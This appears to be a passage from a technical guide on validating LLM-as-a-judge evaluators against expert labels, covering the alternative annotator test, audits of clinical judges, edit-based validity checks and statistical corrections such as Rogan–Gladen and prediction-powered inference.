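| Does the judge put answers in the right order? | Rank correlation | Leniency and a compressed scale |
| Could the judge's scores replace an expert's? | Weighted kappa, Krippendorff's alpha or absolute-agreement ICC | A correct ranking with a constant offset |
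| Will a GRPO reward favour the better answers? | Correlation within questions, or the share of pairs in the right order | Whether the average score is right |
| Which model is better on average? | Correlation between averages per model | Errors on single answers |
| Does the judge agree with experts as well as another expert would? | Kappa or ICC with each expert separately, next to the same figure between experts | Mistakes that the judge and the experts share |

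## When agreement justifies putting the judge in the experts' place

A judge can agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still be a poor replacement for any of them. Suppose two physicians disagree about 18% of medical answers, all of them borderline cases. A judge also disagrees with each physician about 18% of the answers, but it accepts some that recommend a dangerous dose. If this judge replaced a physician, training would reward those dangerous answers. A judge is interchangeable with an expert only if using it changes the resulting decisions no more than using a different expert would.

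Agreement statistics also have no threshold that suits every task, since a kappa of 0.6 may be excellent on one and poor on another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the judge can replace the experts.

### The alternative annotator test

The test compares the judge with one more expert, not with perfect agreement. At least three people label the same items, and so does the judge. The developer then does the following:

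1. Leave one person out.
2. For each item, work out how well the judge's label matches those of the remaining people, and how well the left-out person's label does. With pass-or-fail labels, this is the share of the remaining people who gave the same verdict.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge matches them at least as well as the left-out person, and the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both shares.
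4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's share, because the judge is cheaper.
5. Use a paired t-test to see whether the judge's share is significantly higher than what remains. If so, the judge wins against that person.
6. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests.
7. Replace the experts with the judge only if it wins against at least half of them.

In an invented example, physicians A, B and C and a judge each pass or fail 100 medical answers. All four agree on 60. The judge is the only one to disagree on 15, A on 12, B on 6 and C on 1. On the remaining 6, the judge sides with one physician against the other two.

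Leave out A first. On 15 answers A matches B and C and the judge doesn't, and on 12 the judge matches them and A doesn't. The other 73 are ties, because A and the judge gave the same verdict or because B and C disagreed with each other. So the judge does at least as well as A on 12 + 73 = 85 answers, and A does at least as well as the judge on 15 + 73 = 88. The difference between the shares is 0.03 with a standard error of 0.052. With the allowance of 0.2 that Calderon and colleagues recommend for experts, the test statistic is:

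t = (0.03 − 0.20) ÷ 0.052 = −3.3

| Left out | Judge's share | Physician's share | Physician's share minus 0.20 | p-value | Judge wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.001 | yes |
| B | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.008 | yes |
| C | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.057 | no |

Both wins remain significant after the correction for multiple tests, so the judge beats two of the three physicians and passes. But every physician's share is higher than the judge's, so the judge is the worst of the four at matching the others and passes only because of the allowance. It would not beat any of the physicians with an allowance of 0.15 or 0.1.

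On Calderon and colleagues' ten datasets, nearly every model failed when ε was below 0.05 and passed when it was above 0.3. They suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained non-experts and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost more and are usually more reliable. They accept any value that researchers can justify, including by the consequences of mistakes. For a reward in medical training, those consequences seem a good reason to go below 0.2, even though physicians are expensive.

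The test assumes that the items are a random sample and that the group's labels are close to the truth. If the experts share a mistake, a judge that also makes it has an advantage in the test. A judge can also pass because the annotators it is compared with were careless, so Calderon and colleagues want researchers to report how well the annotators agreed. They recommend 50 to 100 items, and at least 30 for the t-test. The t-test also treats items as independent, but several answers to the same question are not independent.

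Calderon and colleagues tried the test on six models from 2024. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed on eight of the ten datasets, but none passed on MT-Bench or on a set of news summaries called SummEval. Results also varied within individual datasets. When judging photographs of skin lesions, the models could replace the annotators on questions about colour but had trouble with questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was symmetrical.

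Having the same people label enough of the same items is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) collected 20 datasets, 11 of which did not meet the older test's requirements. Its version of the test needs no record of who gave which label. It draws at least three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement, over many random resamples of the items. By default, a judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement (one minus alpha) by less than 10% in at least 95% of the resamples. The allowed drop in alpha therefore depends on how much the people disagree. If the experts' alpha is 0.80, their disagreement is 0.20, so the mixed panel's alpha has to stay above 0.78.

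The 18 models tested as judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. The figure rose to 47% when Omar and colleagues counted each judge's best result from five prompting methods, but this is a little inflated because each judge had five chances to pass. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task.

Both tests average over items, so a judge can pass either one while making a few very harmful mistakes. A developer has to look at the decisions to find out whether that matters.

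### An audit of German clinical texts

In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) did this with texts from a German university hospital. They already had expert labels for four datasets in three scoring formats.

| Texts | Experts | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of 105 radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Three or four clinicians each | Scored seven criteria from 1 to 5 |
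| 97 summaries of nursing records | At least four raters each | Scored eight criteria from 1 to 5 and flagged stigmatizing language |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a person and one by a model | Four clinicians | Chose the better one on five criteria, or called a tie |
| 710 sections of letters to cancer patients | Two oncologists | Marked clinical errors and how serious they were |

Six open-weight models with 24 to 235 billion parameters judged the same texts. The researchers gave them the clinicians' rating form either alone, with the detailed rules used to train the clinicians, or with example judgments. They also tried a majority vote of three judges.

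Every judge's average error on the report summaries was significantly larger than the clinicians' 0.53 points. On the nursing summaries, most judges did about as well as the clinicians. No judge matched the clinicians' overall accuracy at choosing between discharge summaries. The judges caught from 13% to 90% of the serious errors in the patient letters. Adding detailed rules made every model's 1-to-5 scores less accurate, while adding examples helped most models. No prompt improved any model's results in all three formats.

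The researchers then took a well-performing judge for each format and counted how many of the experts' decisions would change if it replaced the panel. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, given examples, changed 57.2% of the 1-to-5 scores and 41.7% of the pairwise winners. Qwen3-235B, given rules, missed 10.2% of the errors that an oncologist had called major or critical. The margins are wide, at 49% to 65% for the scores, 27% to 58% for the winners and 5% to 18% for the missed errors.

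The first figure may be less bad than it sounds, because it has no human comparison. Individual clinicians' scores were also off by an average of 0.53 points on report summaries and 0.82 on nursing summaries. If most of those errors were a single point, replacing the panel with one of its own members might also have changed half the scores or more. The experts called 8% of the pairwise comparisons ties and gpt-oss-120b never did, so some of the changed winners were in comparisons the experts had called ties.

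The direction of the errors is more worrying than their number. On report summaries, gpt-oss-120b overrated brevity by an average of 1.31 points and accuracy by 0.66. On nursing summaries, it underrated thoroughness by 1.05. It overrated usefulness in one dataset and underrated it in the other, so a developer could not correct the scores by subtracting the same amount from both. The 10.2% figure may also make the results look better than they are. The researchers chose Qwen3-235B because it caught the most errors, but it also raised many false alarms. As a result, it had the lowest overall agreement with the oncologists when given the same prompt (an AC1 of 0.52).

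Each judge was given every pair of discharge summaries in both orders. Reversing the order changed 17% of verdicts for the most stable judge, a version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering, and 34% for MedGemma 27B, a model with extra medical training. MedGemma matched the experts 54% of the time when the human-written summary came first and 30% when it came second.

When the order of the two summaries changed, all six judges changed their verdicts towards the model-written summary more often than towards the human one (32% and 2% of items for MedGemma). A judge that reverses its verdict in this way has picked the same position both times, so these reversals are evidence of a preference for the first position. Pakull and colleagues interpret the difference as a preference for model-written text, but a judge that always preferred such text would never reverse its verdict.

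The overall choices are better evidence of an identity effect. The clinicians preferred the human-written summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the model-written one in 7.4%, whereas gpt-oss-120b chose the human-written summary in 66.3% and the model-written one in 33.7%. Some preference for model-written text would explain this difference, but so would ordinary mistakes, because random errors and position bias both move a judge's choices towards an even split.

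The researchers also report that on the 1-to-5 scores, judges diverged most from the experts where the experts were unanimous. This would be alarming, since those should be the clearest cases, but the finding depends on the measure, and the audit gives little reason to think that clear cases are the most dangerous ones. The researchers used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the spread of the judge's scores with that of the experts' scores and, as they acknowledge, is stricter where experts agree. Suppose four experts all give an answer a 4 and the judge gives it a 5. The divergence is 1, the maximum. If the experts give it 3, 4, 4 and 5, the median is still 4 and the judge is still one point off, but the divergence is only 0.55. The judges' average error was slightly lower where the experts agreed, and their pairwise accuracy was higher there than where the experts were split.

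The audit covers one language and one hospital, and without the same texts in English it can't show how much the language mattered. The researchers left out closed models because European privacy law restricts sending patient records to outside companies. All six judges date from 2025, so current models might do better. Each scoring format also had its own texts, so the discharge summaries may have been harder to judge for reasons unrelated to the pairwise format.

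### Two favourable studies

Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested a judge on 1,285 messages that 112 Mayo Clinic patients had sent to a chatbot about their operations. Two physicians separately placed each exchange in one of four categories, then resolved any disagreements, with a third physician if necessary. The categories were questions within the chatbot's remit that it answered well, questions within its remit that it answered badly, messages outside its remit that it properly declined, and messages outside its remit that it should have declined but didn't.

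The judge applied the same scheme, laid out as a decision tree. Its prompt included worked examples, rules for borderline cases and the relevant passages of the clinic's approved guidance. The researchers refined the prompt on 132 simulated questions and then froze it before the main test. The judge chose the same category as the physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852. When the researchers combined the categories into correct and incorrect responses, its sensitivity was 0.946 and its specificity 0.902. In half of the 50 cases where it failed an answer that the physicians considered good, it had rated the answer as not complete or specific enough.

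The chatbot and the judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they could make the same mistakes, although the guidance passages should have reduced that risk. The main results do not show how often two physicians agreed before discussing a case, so it is hard to say whether the judge could replace one. Collaco and colleagues recommend using the judge to choose which exchanges physicians should review, and they don't claim that it could replace a physician.

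The VERA-MH study comes closer to testing interchangeability. VERA-MH is an automated test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), language models played the users in 90 conversations with three chatbots. Three licensed clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. The options for each aspect were best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm and not relevant. GPT-4o then rated the conversations using the same aspects and options.

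Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.76 with GPT-4o added as a fourth rater. Adding a rater is a weaker test than replacing one, because the clinicians' agreement with each other still counts toward alpha. In the published counts, however, two clinicians disagreed in 229 of 1,350 paired ratings (17.0%), and GPT-4o disagreed with a clinician in 232 of 1,350 (17.2%). By this measure, GPT-4o was almost exactly as good as another clinician.

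Again, the averages don't show the errors that matter most. The four judges that Bentley and colleagues tested matched 77% to 85% of the clinicians' consensus ratings of high potential for harm. The study doesn't report this figure for individual clinicians, so we can't tell whether one would have done better. GPT-4o's alpha with the consensus was also much lower for conversations with Gemini 3 (0.71) than for those with the GPT-4o chatbot (0.92). The simulated users were only moderately realistic, and most of the researchers work for Spring Health, the company behind the benchmark.

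### What explains the difference

Newer or stronger models are an unlikely explanation. GPT-4o came out in 2024, before any of the judges in the German audit, and it did as well on VERA-MH as GPT-5.2.

Broad categories probably helped. In the German audit, a judge that gives a 4 where the experts gave a 5 has changed a decision, while a similar difference of opinion would often fall within a single category such as "answered well". The German judges did better with simple categories, and most were right more than 92% of the time about whether a nursing text contained stigmatizing language. But having few options isn't enough, since the pairwise comparisons had only three and produced the lowest agreement.

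Explicit criteria may have helped too, although detailed rules made the German judges' scores worse. But Collaco and colleagues revised their rules after seeing where the judge misread them, whereas the German researchers reused rules written for people. The perioperative judge also had the clinic's guidance to refer to, which should help for the same reason an expert's reference answer helped GPT-4o with finance questions. No study has varied these features one at a time on the same texts, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

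Much of the difference comes from the measure. The table compares the three studies by how many of the bad answers or serious errors the judge missed.

| Study | Agreement with the experts | Bad answers or serious errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pakull and colleagues, patient letters | AC1 0.52 | 10.2% |
| Collaco and colleagues | kappa 0.85 | 9.8% |
| Bentley and colleagues, four judges | alpha 0.77 to 0.82 | 15% to 23% |

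The German study concludes that judges are not a safe substitute for experts, but it reports nearly the same miss rate as the perioperative study and a lower one than VERA-MH. The perioperative judge is clearly better than the German one, because it wrongly failed only 5% of good answers. The studies also used different definitions of a bad answer, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. On the 1-to-5 scores, the German judges reached an AC2 of up to 0.87, and a paper that reported only that figure would have sounded as favourable as the other two.

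A developer therefore can't conclude from any of these studies whether judges in general can replace experts. It is more useful to decide beforehand which mistakes would rule a judge out and to count those separately from overall agreement.

### Whether the judge responds to the right things

All of these comparisons use unselected samples of answers. In such a sample, good answers may differ from bad ones in ways unrelated to what makes them good. Suppose 54 of 60 good medical answers are long and 36 of 40 bad ones are short. A judge that passes every long answer and fails every short one, without reading them, agrees with the experts on 90 of the 100 answers. Its Youden's J is 0.80, compared with 0.60 for the judge in the table of 200 answers. It would also pass the alternative annotator test with the allowance for experts.

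Such a judge lacks *construct validity*, which means that an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure rather than something that merely goes along with it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, test for this by editing a text and checking whether the verdict changes. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit makes no difference to quality and change it when an edit does. The researchers call the share of verdicts correctly kept invariance (S) and the share correctly changed sensitivity (R).

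Neither invariance nor sensitivity means much alone, because a judge that gives every answer the same verdict has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse. Studies of judges' biases mostly measure invariance, for example by swapping the order of two answers, so a judge could pass all of them even if its verdict stayed the same when an answer became wrong.

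Chen and colleagues had judges decide whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some edits broadened a claim, for instance by changing a result about one river basin into one about all basins. Others made it more certain, by deleting "may" or adding "substantially", for example. The harmless edits changed the formatting, tone or clause order.

One family of language models wrote the edits, a second family checked them, and the judges came from neither family. Three human annotators read 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence in each pair had been edited. The researchers kept an edit only if most annotators agreed that it had the intended effect, which left 246 of 288 meaningful edits and 96 of 190 harmless ones.

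Seven judges then graded the sentences. A judge that reacts to small differences will respond to more of the meaningful edits but also to more of the harmless ones, so the researchers chose each judge's cut-off to leave its verdict unchanged on at least 90% of harmless edits. On average, the judges ignored 94.5% of the harmless edits but responded to only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, at 56%, and Llama 4 Scout the least, at 9%.

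| Meaningful edit | Share of edits that changed the verdict |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 45% |
| Extending the claim to another field | 45% |
| Removing the conditions of the result | 38% |
| Turning one observation into a general rule | 36% |
| Widening the population | 30% |
| Adding an intensifier | 24% |
| Removing a hedge such as "may" | 21% |

All seven judges detected broader claims more often than more confident ones (38% versus 26% on average). Using such a judge as the reward would do little to discourage a policy from expressing more certainty than its evidence supports.

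The low sensitivity is partly due to the strict cut-off, and a looser one would have caught more of the meaningful edits. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the annotators saw both versions side by side while the judges graded each sentence by itself. People would probably miss some deleted hedges under those conditions. Most of the judges were small, cheap models. The study covers only one kind of error, and it provides little evidence about length, because the annotators disagreed about whether padding and added detail were harmless and the researchers dropped those edits.

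Chen and colleagues also show how easily a judge can match human labels for the wrong reason. They trained simple predictors that saw only surface features of two answers, such as length, punctuation and formatting. On four public sets of paired answers, these predictors picked the labelled winner 55% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The highest figure was for human votes in MT-Bench. RewardBench, a test for reward models, was designed so that they couldn't succeed by choosing the longer answer, but choosing the shorter one was right 59.7% of the time. Surface features can reflect real quality, so these results don't prove that the labels are wrong. But agreeing with 67% of MT-Bench votes doesn't show that a judge understood the answers.

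On SummEval, the small model Mistral 7B passed the alternative annotator test for one quality, whether a summary is consistent with its article, and did much better than GPT-4o and Gemini. But its scores across the whole dataset correlated with the experts' at only 0.12. The experts had given 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency, and Mistral also gave mostly 5s, while the other models gave a 5 about 30% of the time. Calderon and colleagues treat the match in distribution as real agreement, but also suggest giving rare labels more weight. A judge that scores nearly everything 5 is almost useless as a reward, however well it matches the experts.

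A developer can test the medical judge with small edits. For the acidosis question, the developer starts with an answer that recommends 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours and changes only the dose, to 780 mEq. The verdict should go from pass to fail. The developer then adds accurate background that doesn't affect the advice to the answer with the dangerous dose, and the verdict should remain a fail. A physician has to confirm that each edit does what the developer intended, which takes much less time than grading a new answer. The same test would distinguish judge R from judge S, since only judge S is more likely to pass a bad answer when it is longer.

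## Correcting the judge's average with a small set of expert labels

A judge that can't replace an expert can still help measure how good a policy is. Suppose the judge passed 54% of a new batch of 10,000 medical answers. The developer wants to know what share the experts would have passed, but has expert labels only for the 200 answers in the calibration set. The experts passed 60% of those and the judge passed 66%, so its 54% for the new batch is probably wrong too.

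Several methods combine the judge's many verdicts with a few expert labels. Their estimates of the average for this batch are 40%, 48% and 52%, which differ because the methods make different assumptions about what the batch has in common with the calibration set. All of them can show whether a policy has improved, but they correct only the average, not the reward scores of individual answers.

### Two ways to correct an average

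Rogan and Gladen published their method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It starts from the equation, introduced earlier, that links the judge's pass rate to the true one. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90, its specificity 0.70 and its Youden's J 0.60, and in terms of J the equation is:

judge's pass rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true pass rate

Solving for the true pass rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

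true pass rate = (judge's pass rate − (1 − specificity)) ÷ J

For the new batch this is (0.54 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.40. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the same sensitivity and specificity to show that the judge's average is too high when the true pass rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. Subtracting a fixed amount would therefore not work for every batch.

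When J is small, dividing by it turns a small error in specificity into a large error in the corrected rate. A weaker judge with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50 has a J of 0.10. It passes 50% of answers if all are bad and 60% if all are good. A pass rate of 54% again gives a corrected rate of 40%, but the correct figure is 50% if the specificity is actually 0.52, and 25% if it is 0.48. With the original judge, an error of the same size would move the estimate only to 42% or 38%.

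With only 80 answers that the experts failed, the standard error of the estimated specificity is over 5 points, too large to estimate it to within 2 points. A specificity of 0.45 would give a corrected pass rate of −20%. Lee and colleagues cut intervals off at 0 and 1, which removes impossible values but doesn't reduce the underlying uncertainty. When J is zero, no correction is possible because the judge passes good and bad answers at the same rate.

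Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. The experts' average on any set of answers equals the judge's average plus the average gap between them. PPI takes the judge's average from the batch and the gap from the calibration set:

estimate = judge's average on the batch + average of (expert − judge) on the calibration set

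This gives 0.54 + (0.60 − 0.66) = 0.48. The same formula works for scores from 1 to 10.

### Why the two answers differ

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is right if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new batch as on the calibration set. A judge that passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones will pass 54% of a batch in which 40% are good, so its average is 14 points too high. On the calibration set, its average was only 6 points too high because a smaller share of the answers were bad, and PPI subtracts only those 6 points.

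PPI needs the labelled answers to come from the same population as the batch, ideally as a random sample of it. In this example they clearly don't. The judge passed 66% of the calibration set and 54% of the batch, a difference of about 3.6 standard errors. If it had passed 66% of the batch, both methods would have given 60%. A large disagreement between the two methods is therefore a useful warning that the labelled answers may not represent the batch, and checking for it takes no extra work.

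However, the warning doesn't show that Rogan–Gladen is right. Perhaps 60% of the new answers are still good, but the judge's sensitivity has dropped to 0.70 because it more often rejects good answers written in their style. It would then pass 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 54% of the batch, as before, and both corrections would be wrong. The judge's pass rate is the same in both cases, so the developer needs some expert labels from the new batch to tell which case applies.

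Lee and colleagues argue that it is more plausible to assume that error rates carry over from the calibration set to the batch, since the judge and its prompt stay the same while the share of good answers varies. In their simulations, the batch had a true pass rate of 50% and the calibration set's ranged from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased, but PPI did not. This result follows from the simulations' assumption that the judge's error rates are fixed.

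Judges' real error rates can vary a great deal from one dataset to another. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used judges to estimate the share of images with wrong labels in a hard test set. Correcting the judges' results with error rates from four other image sets gave estimates from 42% to 87%, while using error rates measured against human labels gave 48%. The judges found about two thirds of the wrong labels in one group of images and almost none in another, which helps explain why the error rates didn't transfer.

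If the error rates depend on a known feature, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them separately for each group of answers and then combining the corrected rates. This would work for judge S, which passes 60% of long bad answers and no short bad ones. A batch with more long answers would lower its overall specificity but not change the specificity within each group. But training can also change a judge's error rates in ways that no recorded feature captures.

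### Giving the judge the right weight

PPI gives the judge's verdicts full weight even if they are worthless. If the judge decided by tossing a coin, the gap between its verdict and the expert's would vary about twice as much as the expert labels themselves, so the estimate would be worse than the experts' average alone. PPI++, a later version, adds a weight λ to prevent this:

estimate = experts' average on the calibration set + λ × (judge's average on the batch − judge's average on the calibration set)

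With λ = 0 the judge's verdicts don't affect the estimate, and with λ = 1 the formula is ordinary PPI. The best λ minimizes the variance of the estimate. For a very large batch, it is the covariance between the expert's and the judge's verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's. When verdicts are pass or fail, this equals the experts' pass rate on answers the judge passed minus their pass rate on answers it failed. The experts passed 108 of the 132 answers that the judge passed (82%) and 12 of the 68 that it failed (18%), so λ is 0.64. The estimate is 0.60 + 0.64 × (0.54 − 0.66) = 0.52.

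Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, reach the same figure by another route. Their estimator replaces every verdict with the experts' pass rate for answers that got that verdict, which is 0.82 for a pass and 0.18 for a failure. It averages these values over the batch and then adds the average remaining error on the calibration set, which is zero here:

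0.54 × 0.82 + 0.46 × 0.18 = 0.52

The efficient estimator is so called because, in large samples, no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance under the same assumptions. PPI++ is just as good for pass-or-fail verdicts, but it may not be for graded scores, because it fits a straight line between the judge's scores and the experts'. Suppose the experts give average scores of 1, 2 and 9 to answers that the judge scores 1, 2 and 3. The efficient estimator can fit a separate value for each of the judge's scores, and in simulations of this kind it gave narrower intervals than PPI++, although both were unbiased.

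*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that Rogan–Gladen also fits the PPI++ formula, with λ = 1/J. The methods therefore differ only in λ, which sets how much the judge's 12-point drop between the calibration set and the batch changes the estimate.

| Method | λ | Estimate | What must carry over to the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 0 | 60% | The experts' pass rate |
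| PPI++ or the efficient estimator | 0.64 | 52% | The share of good answers among the judge's passes, and among its failures |
| PPI | 1 | 48% | The gap between the judge's and the experts' averages |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 40% | The judge's sensitivity and specificity |

If the labelled answers are a random sample of the batch, every condition in the last column holds and the four estimates differ only by chance. If the sample is not random, at most one of the four is likely to be right. The 52% estimate would be right if, for example, someone had taken answers from the original population and kept a larger share of those the judge failed, but it would be wrong if the policy had become worse. With constant error rates and a true pass rate of 40%, experts would pass only 67% of the judge's passes, not 82%.

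### Which method gives the narrowest interval

A corrected average also needs an interval. For Rogan–Gladen the variance is approximately:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] ÷ J²

Here p is the judge's pass rate on the n answers in the batch, θ is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of answers that the experts failed and passed. For the new batch, the 95% interval runs from about 29% to 51%. The 10,000 judged answers contribute only 2% of the variance, so judging more answers would hardly narrow the interval. The 80 answers that the experts failed contribute 87% of the variance, because they determine the specificity.

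Lee and colleagues propose dividing the expert labels between failed and passed answers to suit the batch. For this batch, their rule gives about three failed answers for every two passed ones, which would narrow the margin from 11 points to between 9 and 10. But nobody knows which answers the experts will fail until they have labelled them. Labelling more of the answers the judge failed helps only partly, and the results then need the reweighting described earlier.

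The methods are easier to compare when their assumptions all hold. Suppose the 200 labelled answers are a random sample from the batch's population, and the judge passes 66% of the batch. All the estimates are then 60%, with these margins:

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±8.7 points |
| PPI | ±5.9 points |
| PPI++ or the efficient estimator | ±5.4 points |

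The Rogan–Gladen correction can give a worse estimate than ignoring the judge and averaging the expert labels. Lee and colleagues work out when this happens for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity. Both must exceed about 0.85 before the correction can beat the same number of expert labels used alone, and at 0.90 it does so only when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. The main reason to use Rogan–Gladen is that it may still work when the expert labels come from a different batch, in which case their average alone would be no use.

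Chen and colleagues prove that the order in the table holds generally in large samples. PPI++ is as precise as both the efficient estimator and a maximum-likelihood estimator, PPI is less precise, and Rogan–Gladen is the least precise unless the judge is perfect. They simulated judges with sensitivities and specificities from 0.6 to 0.8, using 20, 100 or 200 human labels out of 2,000 answers. When both rates were 0.6, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

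They then tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They took three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes each, used a random 10% of the votes for calibration, and repeated the split 1,000 times. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges. The average widths of the 90% intervals were:

| Method | Width of the interval for the win rate |
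|---|---|
| PPI++, efficient estimator and maximum likelihood | 27 to 30 points |
| PPI | 35 to 44 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points |

All of these intervals contained the true win rate at least about as often as they should. In some cases, intervals around the judge's uncorrected average never contained it. But even the best methods gave intervals no narrower than the 41 to 49 votes in each calibration set would give alone, which is about 24 to 26 points. The judges' J ranged from only 0.14 to 0.46, and with so few votes the correction adds some uncertainty.

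### One calibration set for several models

Developers usually want to compare models, or successive versions of one policy. Labelling answers from each is expensive. Measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them reduces that expense, but it works only if the rates are the same for every model's answers.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider a judge that marks answers by comparing them with its own. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so their true scores are 85% and 95%. The judge marks the extra correct answers as wrong because they differ from its own, and it marks the models' wrong answers as right because they match. It therefore gives A 95% and B 85%, which reverses their ranking.

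Fiedler measured what reuse does to a comparison between two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, so their true accuracy was known. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final choice and decided whether it led to the right answer. Fiedler calibrated them on a random third of the questions and tested the methods on the rest. These are the results for biology with Mistral Large as the judge:

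| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Judge's uncorrected average | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on each model | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 |

The estimates are medians over resampled data, so the differences don't match the columns exactly. The shared correction made Gemma's estimate far worse than no correction at all, and its 95% interval for the difference, −49 to −19 points, excluded the truth by a wide margin. The judge had recognized 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so the correction treated many of Gemma's good answers as bad. Fiedler gives a formula for the resulting error:

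error = [true pass rate × difference in sensitivity − (1 − true pass rate) × difference in specificity] ÷ J

Each difference is the rate for the model being estimated minus the rate for the calibration model, and J comes from the calibration model. For Gemma, the formula gives an error of −46 points, which accounts for most of the actual error of −52 points.

A shared correction can't reverse a wrong ranking. The assumed specificity is the same for both models, so it cancels out of the comparison, and the corrected difference is the judge's difference divided by J. Since J is between 0 and 1 for any useful judge, dividing by it enlarges the difference without changing its sign.

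Calibrating Rogan–Gladen separately on each model removed the false confidence but left an interval from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead using no more labels in total than the shared correction, though it overstated the lead. Three of its four intervals for biology, across two judges and two label counts, excluded the true difference. All four intervals use the same random split of the questions, so an unlucky split may partly explain the misses.

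Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval for the difference. This check gives a clear warning for biology, where J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, but not for mathematics. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate (+0.3 points), yet the shared correction with Mistral Large put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ estimated the difference in accuracy at −0.9 points. Checking J for each model also requires labels from each model, and a shared calibration set was attractive because it needed fewer labels, so the check removes much of that advantage.

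### Bounds on the judge's error rates

With few labels, an estimated error rate can be implausible, such as a specificity of 1 because the judge happened to catch all five bad answers. To prevent this, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, restrict the judge's sensitivity and specificity to set ranges. They then find the values of these two rates and the pass rate that together make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. By default, the ranges are 75% credible intervals calculated from the expert labels, so they narrow as labels accumulate.

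On two real tasks, detecting toxic comments and unsafe answers, the bounds reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly the same reduction as adding 10% more labels. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and using separate bounds for each group reduced the error by up to about 30%, equivalent to adding about 40% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

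The bounds introduce some bias. If they exclude the judge's true error rates, the estimate stays wrong however many answers the judge scores, while the reduction in random error that the bounds provide shrinks as the data grow. Shen and colleagues show that when bad answers are rare, the most harmful mistake is a wrong bound on how often the judge marks good answers as bad. If 5% of answers are bad, this mistake matters 19 times as much as an equally large one about how often the judge catches bad answers. Bounds borrowed from another model or task therefore carry the same risk as a shared calibration set.

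### How many expert labels are needed

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the whole exercise as a study in two stages. The judge scores all N answers, and experts label a random n of them. The size of n depends on R², the squared correlation between the experts' labels and the best prediction of them from the judge's scores. If the developer would need n* expert labels without a judge, Kim's formula comes to:

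1/n* = (1 − R²)/n + R²/N

Suppose n* is 200 and R² is 0.70. If the judge scores 400 answers, 93 expert labels are enough, and if it scores 2,000, 65 are enough. The number of labels needed never falls below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here, however many answers the judge scores. Once the number needed is close to this floor, judging more answers is a waste of money.

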